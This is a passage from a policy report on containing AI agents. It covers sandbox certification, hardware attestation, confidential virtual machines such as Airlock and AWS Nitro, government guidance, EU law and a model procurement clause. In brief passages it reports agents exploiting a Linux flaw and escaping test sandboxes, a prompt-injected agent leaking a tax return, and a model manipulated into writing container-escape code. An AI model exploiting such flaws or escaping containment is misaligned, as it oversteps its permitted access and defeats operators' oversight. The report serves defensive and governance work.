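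The profile also requires resistance only to attackers with "basic" attack potential, the lowest rank in Common Criteria. Evaluators rank an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. A model that can find new flaws greatly reduces the time and expertise needed, so attacks that once ranked higher may now be within reach of anyone who can pay for the model. Such a certificate could support the first of the three containment levels proposed earlier, but it would be poor evidence of containment for an agent taking a cybersecurity evaluation.

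NIAP allows about six months for an evaluation, and preparing for one takes more time. Cloud Hypervisor, the engine beneath Arrakis, had 12 new releases in 471 days. At that rate, four or five more would appear during the evaluation, so the certified version would be out of date when the certificate arrived. After a patch, the developer sends NIAP an analysis of the changes. NIAP can extend the certificate to cover minor changes, but major ones require another evaluation. In the meantime, an operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

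### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and handle keys. An accredited laboratory tests a module's algorithms, key handling and self-tests. A joint US and Canadian program then reviews the laboratory's report, often after a long wait.

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.1.2 in August 2023. Its module received a FIPS 140 certificate 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month that support for the 3.1 series ended. The certificate was still useful because OpenSSL keeps the certified module separate from the rest of the library, so users can combine the old module with a newer library and still receive most security fixes.

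A fix inside the module is harder to deliver. The program has a faster route for published flaws, but the repaired module still has no certificate until the program approves it. NIST treats encryption without a certificate as no protection for federal data, so a government user who installs the fix before approval can break the rule.

OpenSSL's separation would be useful for containment too. A developer could seek a certificate for a small component that rarely changes, and update the software around it freely. Firecracker's monitor program might qualify, but it depends on the host's Linux kernel, which is enormous and needs frequent fixes.

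### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. They include limits on the systems an agent can access, restrictions on unsafe tool calls and protection for the environment where the model runs.

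An accredited auditor examines the company's policies, settings and records, and outside testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months. The certificate stays valid after a patch because the next round of tests covers the new version. A product that changed as often as Cloud Hypervisor would have two or three releases between rounds.

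This schedule suits software that changes constantly, but AIUC-1 does little to test the isolation boundary. Its tests mostly concern the agent's behavior, which depends on the model and the framework. A supplier could move its agents from microVMs to ordinary containers and probably get the same results, since a test that tries to trick an agent into a harmful tool call does not attack the kernel. The ministry could use the certificate as evidence that the supplier manages its agents responsibly, but would still need separate evidence that the sandbox is secure.

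### Certificates that allow for patches

Tying a certificate to one version makes sense because an update can weaken a boundary as well as repair it, and evaluators cannot vouch for code they have not seen. For example, a pre-2023 evaluation of gVisor would not have covered the change that let its Sentry open host files directly.

For containment, though, delaying a fix is usually the greater danger. A rule that made operators wait months for a certified fix would have left systems open to the published Linux flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026.

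One way to handle patches is to evaluate the developer's method of issuing them along with the product. The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, which took effect in February 2025, allows this. The developer can then use the approved method for certain kinds of fix, including those for critical flaws, under the existing certificate. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, took another approach in 2025, when it began accepting patched versions of a validated encryption module.

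Under continuous assessment, a containment scheme could have experts review the design once a year, run automated tests on every release and suspend the certificate if an operator missed a patch deadline. Between annual reviews, users would run some code that no expert had reviewed, and the automated tests would probably miss a subtle new flaw in it. That risk seems better than running code with a flaw that attackers already know about.

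None of these arrangements would tell the ministry which version the supplier is running.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose the ministry owns the API key for the exchange-rate service and will release it only to a sandbox with approved software. It can set up a key service that carries out four steps.

1. **Measure the software.** As the machine starts, a trusted component computes a hash of what it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes.
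2. **Sign the measurement with a fresh challenge.** The key service sends a random number that it has never used before. The machine returns the number and the measurement, signed with a key that the software in the sandbox cannot read. Without the random number, a compromised machine could send a recording of an honest answer from last week.
3. **Compare it with expected values.** The key service checks the signature, the random number and the measurement against its list of approved software.
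4. **Release the credentials.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the API key so that only the machine it has just checked can read it. Otherwise, convert.py gets no exchange rate.

The list in the third step can connect attestation to certification. A certifier could publish the hash of each approved release and withdraw that hash when a serious flaw becomes known. Machines running the old version would fail the next check and receive no new keys. The certifier would have to add the repaired version's hash quickly, because machines with the fix installed would also fail until it did.

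The expected value is only as trustworthy as the process that produced it. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a study of AWS's locked-down virtual machines by the security company Trail of Bits, advises developers to minimize the parties they implicitly trust when they build an image. If someone tampers with a component before the build, the expected hash is computed from the tampered image, so the machine passes the check.

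### Confidential virtual machines

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the guest, but the host can read and change the guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor also protects the guest's memory from the host. The host still supplies memory and processor time, so it can slow or stop the guest. Processors from AMD and Intel support confidential virtual machines, and Arm has published its own design.

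A confidential virtual machine, which protects the software inside it from the host, is more useful for the supervisor than for the agent. The supervisor is the program that checks the agent's requests and holds its keys. If an agent escapes to the host, it may be able to change the supervisor's rules or steal the keys. Running the supervisor in a confidential virtual machine can prevent this. It also makes attestation more meaningful, because the host's administrator cannot simply alter the software in memory after the check.

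If the agent and the supervisor share one confidential virtual machine, both are protected from the host, but an agent that takes over the guest kernel also takes over the supervisor. Airlock, a design published in November 2026, therefore runs them in two separate confidential virtual machines.

### How Airlock connects its two machines

In Airlock, the agent's virtual machine has only two devices for outside access, one for network connections and one for files. The supervisor's machine serves both, and the two machines exchange data through a 32 MB block of memory that the host cannot read. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors to enforce this arrangement even if the agent controls its own kernel.

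Each machine has a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The firmware compares the policies with the machines' actual measurements, connects the shared memory and cuts off any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither policy can change after that. The firmware then adds the accepted policy to the measurements of the supervisor's machine.

The ministry's key service can therefore use one signed answer to check which supervisor software is present and which agent machine it is paired with. It can also check that nobody else can read the memory they share, and that the agent's machine cannot share memory with the host. If all of this is acceptable, the key service sends the real API key to the supervisor, and convert.py gets only a placeholder.

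Airlock can also keep a record for outsiders. The supervisor's machine logs the agent's file accesses and connections and sends the log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has recorded it. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor, the earlier records survive, except for a few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted requests and domain lookups. For example, Abdollahi and colleagues write that a booking website could verify that a request came from an agent under a known policy.

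### Airlock's prototype and its costs

Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that the design works. They measured its speed on the development board mentioned earlier, which imitates Arm's protections in software.

| What they measured | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Socket throughput between agent and supervisor | 51 to 70% lower |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% shorter |
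| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 118% longer |
| Direct file reads and writes | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues | 35% lower throughput |
| Local work during an average agent task | 20.7 seconds instead of 15.5 |
| Whole task, without the ledger | 7% longer |

Even after a large loss of throughput, the socket connection still carried between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second. The board's network card can carry only 2.5, so it would limit a large download first. Whole tasks slowed much less than the local work because model calls took more than 70% of the time.

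The ledger added more delay. Each new encrypted connection waited an average of 259 ms, and a task opened about 15 of them, which added 3.8 seconds per task. The total delay would be much longer for an agent that opens hundreds of short connections.

Part of the slowdown may come from splitting the processor cores, since the ordinary setup had three in one machine while Airlock gave the agent two and the supervisor one. The comparison covered only 12 tasks, and nobody checked whether the agents' answers were correct. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware. For now, the results are good evidence that the design is practical for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model, but much weaker evidence about large software builds.

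Airlock's guarantees explicitly exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or its firmware, denial of service, incorrect output from the agent and misuse of services that the policy allows. Airlock reduces hidden channels, such as signals in the timing of operations, but does not eliminate them. Stored data needs separate protection against someone restoring an older copy. The exclusion of physical attacks would matter to the ministry because the supplier it wants to check may have the server in its own building.

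The trusted computing base covers the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the system. They leave versions for AMD and Intel processors to future work, which would need those companies' cooperation.

### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Nitro Sandboxes are already on sale. An operator selects the mode that supports attestation by setting the pod's runtimeClassName to "confidential-sandbox" (Cross, 2026, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*).

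InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the confidential mode can require attestation before keys are released. It also lists the product's limits, including no direct access to graphics processors, a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor and the loss of half the computing capacity on some servers. The feature costs nothing extra, but an operator who loses half a server's capacity still pays for the whole server.

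AWS's pages on an older product, Nitro Enclaves, describe the exchange in detail, though Sandboxes may differ in some respects. The enclave asks the Nitro hypervisor for a signed document that contains the enclave's measurements, and can then attach the document to a request to an outside service. For AWS's own key service, KMS, the customer writes the expected measurements into the rules for a key. AWS says KMS then permits an operation with that key only if the document matches. Customers who use another company's key service may have to build the check themselves, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives instructions for doing so.

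AWS extended attestation to ordinary rented servers in September 2025. Before that, customers could configure a server to exclude their own administrators but could not verify that a particular server had this configuration, as AWS (2025) acknowledged. Two values in the signed document for these servers never change. They correspond to the earliest startup code, which AWS controls, and AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that keeping them constant allows AWS to update that code safely. This solves the patch problem for one component, since an update does not make every customer's expected values obsolete, but customers cannot tell from those values which version of the code a server used.

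| | Airlock | Nitro Sandboxes in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of agent and supervisor | Built into the design | Left to the operator |
| Issuer of the attestation evidence | Processor firmware | The Nitro hypervisor |
| Destination of the real key | The supervisor's machine | The sandbox that passes the check |
| Network policy | Enforced by the attested supervisor | Separate controls set by the operator |
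| Status in late 2026 | Prototype on imitated hardware | Available in AWS's commercial regions |

The third row matters for agents because an agent placed in the sandbox that receives the key can read the key if it takes over that sandbox. The operator could avoid this by running the supervisor and the agent in separate sandboxes. Confidential mode also prevents host administrators from reading the agent's memory. This rules out one way of watching for misbehavior, so the operator needs logs from outside the agent's sandbox.

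With Nitro, customers rely on AWS for the hardware, the hypervisor that signs the evidence, and usually the key service that checks it. Outside review can support that trust in a way that attestation cannot. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 third-party review of the Nitro System's security claims. On its newest Arm servers, AWS also uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that code has a stated property, for the component that keeps workloads apart. CRN's *AWS re:Invent 2025* repeats the claim that this provides "mathematical certainty" of isolation. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than passing tests, but only for the code and properties it covers.

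### Loaded software can still fail

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* states that attestation can prove that "only trusted software, drivers, and boot processes" are running on a server. "Trusted" means that the software matches the values the customer chose to accept. Attestation would have correctly identified the package service in OpenAI's test environment, but it would not have revealed the service's undiscovered flaws.

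The measurement also dates from when the software loaded. If an agent later exploits a flaw to take control of a running program, the startup measurement stays the same, and the machine can still pass the next check. A fresh challenge proves that the answer is new but does not make the machine measure its memory again. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that attestation does not prove that "measured software remains uncompromised".

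Measuring the policy lets a verifier confirm exactly which one was in force, but not whether it was wise. The policy could still open every public website to the agent, as NemoClaw's "Personal" setting does.

Attestation is better suited to catching outdated software, such as the old Firecracker version in self-hosted E2B. If the release of E2B's keys had depended on attestation of the Firecracker version, a key service could have refused keys to servers running the old version as soon as the patch deadline passed. The same check would let the ministry detect an old version on its supplier's servers without visiting them.

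## Government guidance, procurement rules and law

A key service can refuse keys to a server that has missed a patch deadline, but someone needs the authority to set the deadline. Guidance doesn't give the ministry that authority, because anyone may ignore it. The deadline becomes binding if it is written into a contract, which applies to the supplier who signs it, or into a law, which applies to every company the law covers.

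By December 2026, several governments had published guidance on containing agents, and the European Union had a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, that covered isolation software. That law regulates the companies that sell the software rather than the organisations that run agents on it, so the ministry still depends mostly on its contract.

### Guidance for testers and users

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises the country's organizations on cybersecurity, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance is for organizations that measure an agent's hacking skills or prepare agents for cyber defense. ASD advises them to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, test their emergency shutdown, and fix flaws as they find them. It warns against relying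 only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

These four key actions describe properties and working practices and do not specify an isolation technology, so a tester could carry out all four with an ordinary container. Many engineers use "harness" for the agent framework, but ASD's "AI testing harness" includes the controls, monitoring and infrastructure around the agent. A supplier who promises a secure harness in a contract could mean either.

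Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed guidance on containing AI agents, and Canada's AI safety institute has published it. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organizations can adapt to their own level of risk. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, says it outlines how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. Both aims are properties, and they are close to the definition of containment. But organizations that choose their own level of risk can follow the same playbook and end up with very different boundaries, so a ministry that wants a fixed minimum has to set one itself.

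The Australian testing guidance does not cover agents in everyday use. For those, ASD refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it issued jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners. One of its recommendations, as CISA summarizes it, is not to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, but a supplier and a buyer could easily disagree about what counts as broad.

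The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to favor internal tasks with clear boundaries and limited permissions, and to leave final decisions to accountable public servants. The price list agent would fit that description while its work stayed internal, but not once it started publishing prices in a shop.

### The American practices of October 2026

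The most specific advice on networks comes from the United States. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It calls them "super intelligence" agents because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

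The first practice lists ten technical controls. Operators should give each agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, use infrastructure once and then discard it. They should restrict communication between agents to intended channels and route network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them.

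Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. It would have applied directly to the shared package service in OpenAI's evaluations. But none of the ten controls specifies how strongly a sandbox must be separated from its host, so an operator could follow them all and still choose between a container and a microVM on price.

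The three agencies also define a "control incident", but a buyer should change the definition before using it in a contract. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. Under a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, even though the instructions came from an attacker. If convert.py sent a tax return to a stranger because of a planted instruction, a supplier that had promised to report only control incidents could argue that it had nothing to report.

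Voluntary rules can still have an effect when an organization takes them seriously. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after an incident of its own. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluations could resume only after the institute had made the changes it promised, including a review of how it designs the tests. No law required the pause, and a company with a product to launch might have decided against it.

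### NIST's initiative and its control overlays

NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February to help industry write standards, reduce the barriers to shared agent protocols, and fund or conduct research into security and identity. It also planned to produce voluntary guidelines of its own. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorization by 2 April.

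NIST's work since then has mostly been about identity and attacks. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. Identity is useful to a key service, which must verify that a request came from the ministry's agent, but it does not stop that agent's script from reading the tax return next to prices.csv.

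In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and of ways to reduce them, with comments due by 18 December. NIST intends it to inform other standards, and a containment standard could use it to describe the attacker that a sandbox must resist.

NIST's AI center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write the October practices. NIST describes the center as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial systems. It would therefore be a natural place for a shared containment test, if NIST decided to develop one.

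NIST's control overlays are closer to a requirement. Federal agencies choose the security controls for their systems from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. A baseline is the standard set of controls for a low-, moderate- or high-impact system, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

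Agents need an overlay because NIST's existing baselines do not require enough containment. Every baseline includes a control called process isolation, which requires a separate execution domain for each process. Any modern operating system provides this, so an agent running directly on its user's laptop would pass. An optional extension requires hardware separation, but NIST counts ordinary memory protection toward it. An overlay would need new wording to require a second kernel or equivalent protection. Default-deny networking would be easier to add, because the moderate and high baselines already include a control for it. The low baseline does not, so the overlay could extend that control to every agent.

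The agent overlays do not seem close to completion. NIST announced in October 2026, on the page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, that it had renamed the project to comply with the executive order. The previous entry, from January, concerns an outline for predictive AI.

### How advice becomes a contract term

An overlay binds a private supplier only if a program or contract requires it. The most direct way to impose that requirement is through FedRAMP's approval of cloud services. FedRAMP's traditional process applies the SP 800-53 baselines to a supplier's service, and other agencies can reuse the result. If FedRAMP adopted an agent overlay, a cloud company could demonstrate its isolation once instead of separately to each customer. A newer process, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence that a service is secure. A test that repeatedly tries to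 contact an unlisted address would suit this process well.

FedRAMP helps much less with a coding agent on an employee's laptop, where the model runs in the cloud but the commands run locally. For such an agent, an agency can set conditions when it buys the software. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchases, could include a standard containment clause for every agency, but changing it is slow. A single agency can put its own security terms in a request for bids much sooner.

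The Defense Department's experience shows that turning guidance into a contract requirement can work well but takes years. In 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information. The department made the list binding through a contract clause, but for years it relied largely on contractors' own statements that they complied. It found those statements unreliable, and in November 2025 it began phasing in a rule that requires many contractors to complete an assessment before they can win a contract. A containment requirement that took ten years would come too late for today's agents. An agency that wants one soon should write it into its own contracts before the general procurement rules require it.

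An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office also gives agencies some support for a right to change suppliers. It tells them to guard against dependence on one AI vendor, including through contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere. It does not extend this to sandbox policies and logs, so the contract would have to name them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and they must provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Manufacturers decide how to meet these requirements after assessing the product's risks.

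The Act classifies some products as "important" because a flaw in them could do damage far beyond the product itself. It puts operating systems in Class I, and hypervisors, container runtimes and firewalls in Class II, the stricter of the two.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Normally none of the special categories | The manufacturer |
| Operating system, including its kernel | Important, Class I | The manufacturer, if it fully applies a recognized standard; otherwise usually an outside body |
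| Hypervisor or container runtime | Important, Class II | An outside body |
| Open-source operating system, hypervisor or container runtime | The same class as above | The manufacturer, if it publishes the technical documentation |

The manufacturer of a Class II product can have an outside body examine the design and then confirm that each copy matches it, or have that body approve and supervise its whole quality system. Where a suitable scheme exists, the manufacturer can also use a European cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level or higher.

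The law therefore treats the layers beneath the framework more strictly than the framework itself, as a framework-independent standard requires. In practice, the difference is smaller than it appears in the table, because runc, gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers are all open source, and a company that sells one of them under an open-source license can assess it itself. Outsiders can check the public documentation for mistakes, which partly makes up for the self-assessment.

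A product's category also depends on its core function, and including an important component does not change the category of the whole product. An office agent that comes with its own virtual machine is still classified as an office agent, so its manufacturer has to take care in choosing components but does not need an outside assessment just because the product includes a hypervisor. The classification of a WebAssembly runtime under the Act is less clear, because it runs programs in isolation, as a container runtime does, but doesn't run an operating system.

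The Cyber Resilience Act's largest gap for agents is cloud services. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs to function, but it does not generally treat a service as a product. A company that runs Firecracker on its own servers and rents out sandboxes is not selling Firecracker. The EU's NIS2 directive gives cloud providers general security duties, but it has no special assessment for hypervisors. The ministry could therefore rent a sandbox whose isolation boundary was never assessed under the Act.

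The Act's rules for appointing assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026, and its reporting duties since 11 September 2026. Its main requirements, including the assessments, apply from 11 December 2027. Until then, a supplier in the EU can legally sell a new container runtime without a Class II assessment, and a ministry that wants the assessment earlier has to ask for it in the contract.

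The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies for 41 standards to support the Act. Those for particular product types are due by 30 October 2026. ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, has been drafting the one for hypervisors and container runtimes. A product that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Class II products must still be assessed even if they follow the standard, which gives the assessor specific requirements to check.

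Under the Act's reporting rules, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", so a manufacturer could reasonably doubt whether the definition covers an agent that escapes its sandbox during a test with no attacker involved. The Act also requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security, and this might cover such an escape. The legislators wrote the definition with human attackers in mind, and the authorities should clarify whether it applies to these escapes before a manufacturer faces the 24-hour deadline.

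### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to the AI system itself. High-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting flaws, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 requires protection against manipulation of the system, while containment mainly protects files, networks and other people from the agent. The two overlap on prompt injection, since a system that resists planted instructions is also less likely to leak a user's tax return. But a supplier could make its model very hard to manipulate, run it with the user's full access, and still have a good argument that it had met Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to the container runtime that the agent runs in, whatever the agent is used for.

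The price list agent would not be high-risk, a category that covers uses such as hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The ministry would face the duty if it used an agent to rank job applicants, even if that agent had far less access to files and networks. The Act's risk categories depend on a system's purpose, but the strength of a sandbox should depend on what the agent can reach and how capable it is.

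The AI Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above.

The Act separately requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A regulator could use this duty to ask a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic how it contains its agents during testing, but not to ask the thousands of companies that run agents on their models.

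### Microsoft's proposals

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) argues for more binding rules, including mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others can verify. For systems that could do serious harm, someone outside the system would control a tested "safety brake" able to pause, isolate or shut down the agent.

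This is the position of one company, which sells cloud computing, identity services and agents. But much of it agrees with the government guidance, and its proposal for independently verifiable records goes further than most of that guidance. Its wording, "outside the model", is too broad to require a control beneath the framework, because the framework is also outside the model. A permission prompt in a coding agent could count as an external control even if a script could do anything after the user clicked "yes". A law based on this wording would need to add that the control must hold while the agent's own code is running.

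Microsoft also wants governments to accept each other's assessments of advanced models where the requirements and methods are equivalent. A similar arrangement would help sandbox suppliers, who could otherwise face a separate test in every country.

### A model clause

The ministry does not have to wait for any of this. The clause below is for agents at the second of the three levels proposed earlier, those that handle customer records or hold a key to a paid service. All the time limits are illustrative.

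1. Minimum boundary. The supplier runs the agent's code in a sandbox. Code that takes over the first component handling its requests still cannot control the host, enter another sandbox or read the buyer's keys.
2. Network. The sandbox refuses every connection, including domain lookups, unless the buyer has approved the destination in writing. Each approval names a reason and ends within 90 days unless the buyer renews it.
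3. Evidence. Before work begins and after every update to a component that enforces clause 1 or 2, the supplier runs the agreed test scripts and sends the buyer the complete results, with versions and settings. An independent tester checks clause 1 once a year. The buyer may run the agreed scripts at any time without notice.
4. Patches. The supplier installs each new release of an enforcing component within 30 days, or within 7 if anyone has published a flaw that could defeat clause 1 or 2. If it misses the deadline, it stops running the agent there.
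5. Logs. The supplier records every permitted and refused connection and every use of a key, in a place that the agent's code cannot change. The buyer can read these records at any time. The supplier reports any breach of clause 1 or 2 within 24 hours of discovering it, whatever the cause.
6. Change of supplier. Within 30 days of a request, the supplier hands over the agent's images, network policy and logs in documented formats. The buyer may move the agent to any sandbox that satisfies clauses 1 and 2.

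The words "whatever the cause" in clause 5 cover cases that the American definition of a control incident leaves out. Clause 6 is weaker than it looks because network policies have no common format, so a new supplier would have to rewrite the ministry's policy and run the tests again.

Like the earlier egress requirement, the clause does not limit what the agent does with an approved service, so the ministry still needs keys with narrow permissions.

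### Cost to small suppliers

Isolation software such as gVisor and Firecracker is free, so the expense is in the testing and paperwork. In its 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment against SP 800-171 would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. A supplier bidding for a $50,000 price list contract could not afford a similar assessment.

Clause 3 requires an independent tester only once a year because hiring one for every release would cost much more. Software such as Cloud Hypervisor has about nine releases a year, so at a hypothetical $5,000 a visit, testing every release would cost $45,000 instead of $5,000. Once the supplier has set up an automated script, it can test the other releases in minutes.

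Even $5,000 is a lot for a small contract, so buyers should accept a test that another customer has already paid for if the versions and settings are the same. They should also drop the annual test for agents at the lowest level, where suppliers can themselves demonstrate the simpler file and network limits.

The seven-day patch deadline is harder to relax. A company with two employees may miss it during a holiday, and could lose income when it has to stop the agent. It could rent a managed sandbox from a larger company that installs the patches. The clause does pressure small suppliers to depend on a competitor, which some would rather not do. For an agent with access to customer records, that pressure is still better than letting a small supplier run a sandbox with a published flaw.

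### New technology

The model clause specifies properties, so it allows new kinds of sandbox that a clause requiring a microVM would exclude. However, clause 1 is based on the assumption that safety comes from having a second layer. A single small isolation layer with a mathematical proof that code inside cannot get out might be safer than two ordinary layers, but it would fail a test that begins by giving the attacker control of the first layer. The buyer could allow an exception where an independent expert confirms that the proof covers the actual code and hardware. Such products are rare enough that exceptions would not be much of a burden.

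Laws take longer to change than contracts. The Cyber Resilience Act lists hypervisors and container runtimes by name, so the Commission has to amend the list if agents move to a different kind of boundary. A contract for one or two years can change at renewal. It should also not rely on the names of government programs, because these can change during its term. A contract signed in September 2026 that referred to NIST's "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" would have had the wrong title by the end of October.

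### Paper compliance

A supplier can meet every deadline in the clause without containing the agent. It could run the test scripts on a carefully configured machine and the agent on another, or send thousands of pages of logs that nobody at the ministry has time to read. The Defense Department relied on contractors' own statements for years, which suggests the worry is realistic.

The ministry can check part of the clause itself at almost no cost. It can put a small test script in an ordinary job and have the script try to contact a web address that the ministry owns but has never approved. If any traffic reaches that address, the sandbox has failed clause 2, regardless of the supplier's reports. The supplier has little chance to prepare, because the job looks like any other. The ministry can then also test clause 5 by asking for the log entry for the refused connection.

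This check does not work for clause 1, because an ordinary script does not control the first component. For that clause, the ministry has to rely on the annual tester, and on attestation to confirm that the supplier's machine runs the tested software. A dishonest supplier would find it harder to defeat both safeguards than to lie on a form, but a careless tester could still approve a weak boundary.

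The clause also needs a consequence the ministry is willing to enforce. If the agent does important work and no replacement is ready, officials may accept a missed patch deadline rather than stop it, and they probably will if the ministry has never tried to move the agent to another supplier. The ministry should therefore practice the move once, early in the contract, while the old sandbox is still running and a failed attempt would do no harm.

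## Who controls enforcement

A ministry that practices moving its agent to another supplier may find that it controls less of the sandbox than its contract suggests. The old supplier may have picked the isolation software, written most of the network rules and kept the only copy of the logs. Control over enforcement consists of five powers, which different organizations can hold:

- Choosing the boundary: deciding whether convert.py runs in a container, in gVisor or in a microVM.
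- Writing the policy: listing the files, addresses and keys that the script may use.
- Running the enforcement point: operating and updating the component that allows or refuses each action. Whoever does this can usually also switch it off.
- Granting exceptions: letting the script contact an unlisted website, once or for 90 days.
- Holding the logs: keeping the record of what the agent did and deciding who may read it.

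The table shows the usual division, which depends on where enforcement takes place.

| Power | In the framework | At the cloud provider | In the chip maker's hardware | At the organization using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the boundary | The framework maker, through its built-in sandbox | The customer, from the provider's list | The server's owner, from what the chip maker sells | The organization |
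| Writing the policy | The framework maker writes the defaults and users edit them | The customer, often in the provider's format | The server's owner, or customers with access to the settings | The organization |
| Running the enforcement point | The user's computer runs it and the framework maker updates it | The provider | The server's owner, with the chip maker's firmware | The organization |
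| Granting exceptions | The user at the prompt | The customer's administrators | Whoever manages the device | A person the organization names |
| Holding the logs | The user, and sometimes the framework maker | The provider, with copies for the customer | The server's owner | The organization |

A chip maker holds few of these powers from day to day, but it decides what its device can enforce and can change that with a firmware update. An organization that runs everything itself holds all five powers, but needs staff who can patch a hypervisor within a week. More control doesn't always mean better containment, since many small organizations would be safer in a cloud provider's sandbox than in their own.

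### Developers and administrators

When Agent Sandbox launched in November 2025, Google wrote that developers could choose the isolation technology that suited them. In its build of the same software, Red Hat gives that choice to the platform administrator, who sets one field in a template to run sandboxes in Kata Containers. Developers do not have to change their requests.

Red Hat's division makes sense because developers notice slow start-up every day, but an escaped agent may harm other teams whose programs share the server. The administrator is responsible for all of them but may not know what each team's code does. Red Hat therefore advises using Kata for any workload unless the administrator is confident that it doesn't run AI-generated code. A team that wants an ordinary container then has to justify it.

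In Red Hat's demonstration, a malicious user manipulates a model into writing harmful code. The code escapes an ordinary container and reaches the cluster's secrets, but it does not escape Kata's virtual machine. The user clicks the same button in both cases, so developers should at least be able to see which boundary they have, even if they cannot change it.

The template also contains network rules, so one administrator may choose the boundary and write much of the policy. If the same person also approves exceptions and controls the logs, nobody else is likely to notice a mistake. A company can avoid this by having a separate security team approve exceptions and control the logs.

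### What a foundation controls

On 5 November 2026, Google announced that it was donating gVisor, Agent Substrate and OpenRL to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Google said the move puts the projects under vendor-neutral governance (MacAndrew, 2026, *Google Cloud donates three AI projects to CNCF Sandbox*).

Anyone has been able to copy and modify gVisor's code since 2018, but Google owned the name and decided which changes entered the official version. Perot and Chen write that Google is now transferring the name and trademarks. Engineers from other companies will get the right to approve changes, and failing Google's internal tests will no longer block a change. In a later stage, organizations will vote on governance, so Google will not be able to decide alone. Ant Group, Modal and Tines have promised to provide long-term maintainers.

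The donation could also make gVisor faster. Google had offered changes to Linux that would speed up gVisor, but Linux's maintainers rejected them because a single company owned gVisor, according to Perot and Chen. They also suspect other cloud providers hesitated to build products on software that Google controlled.

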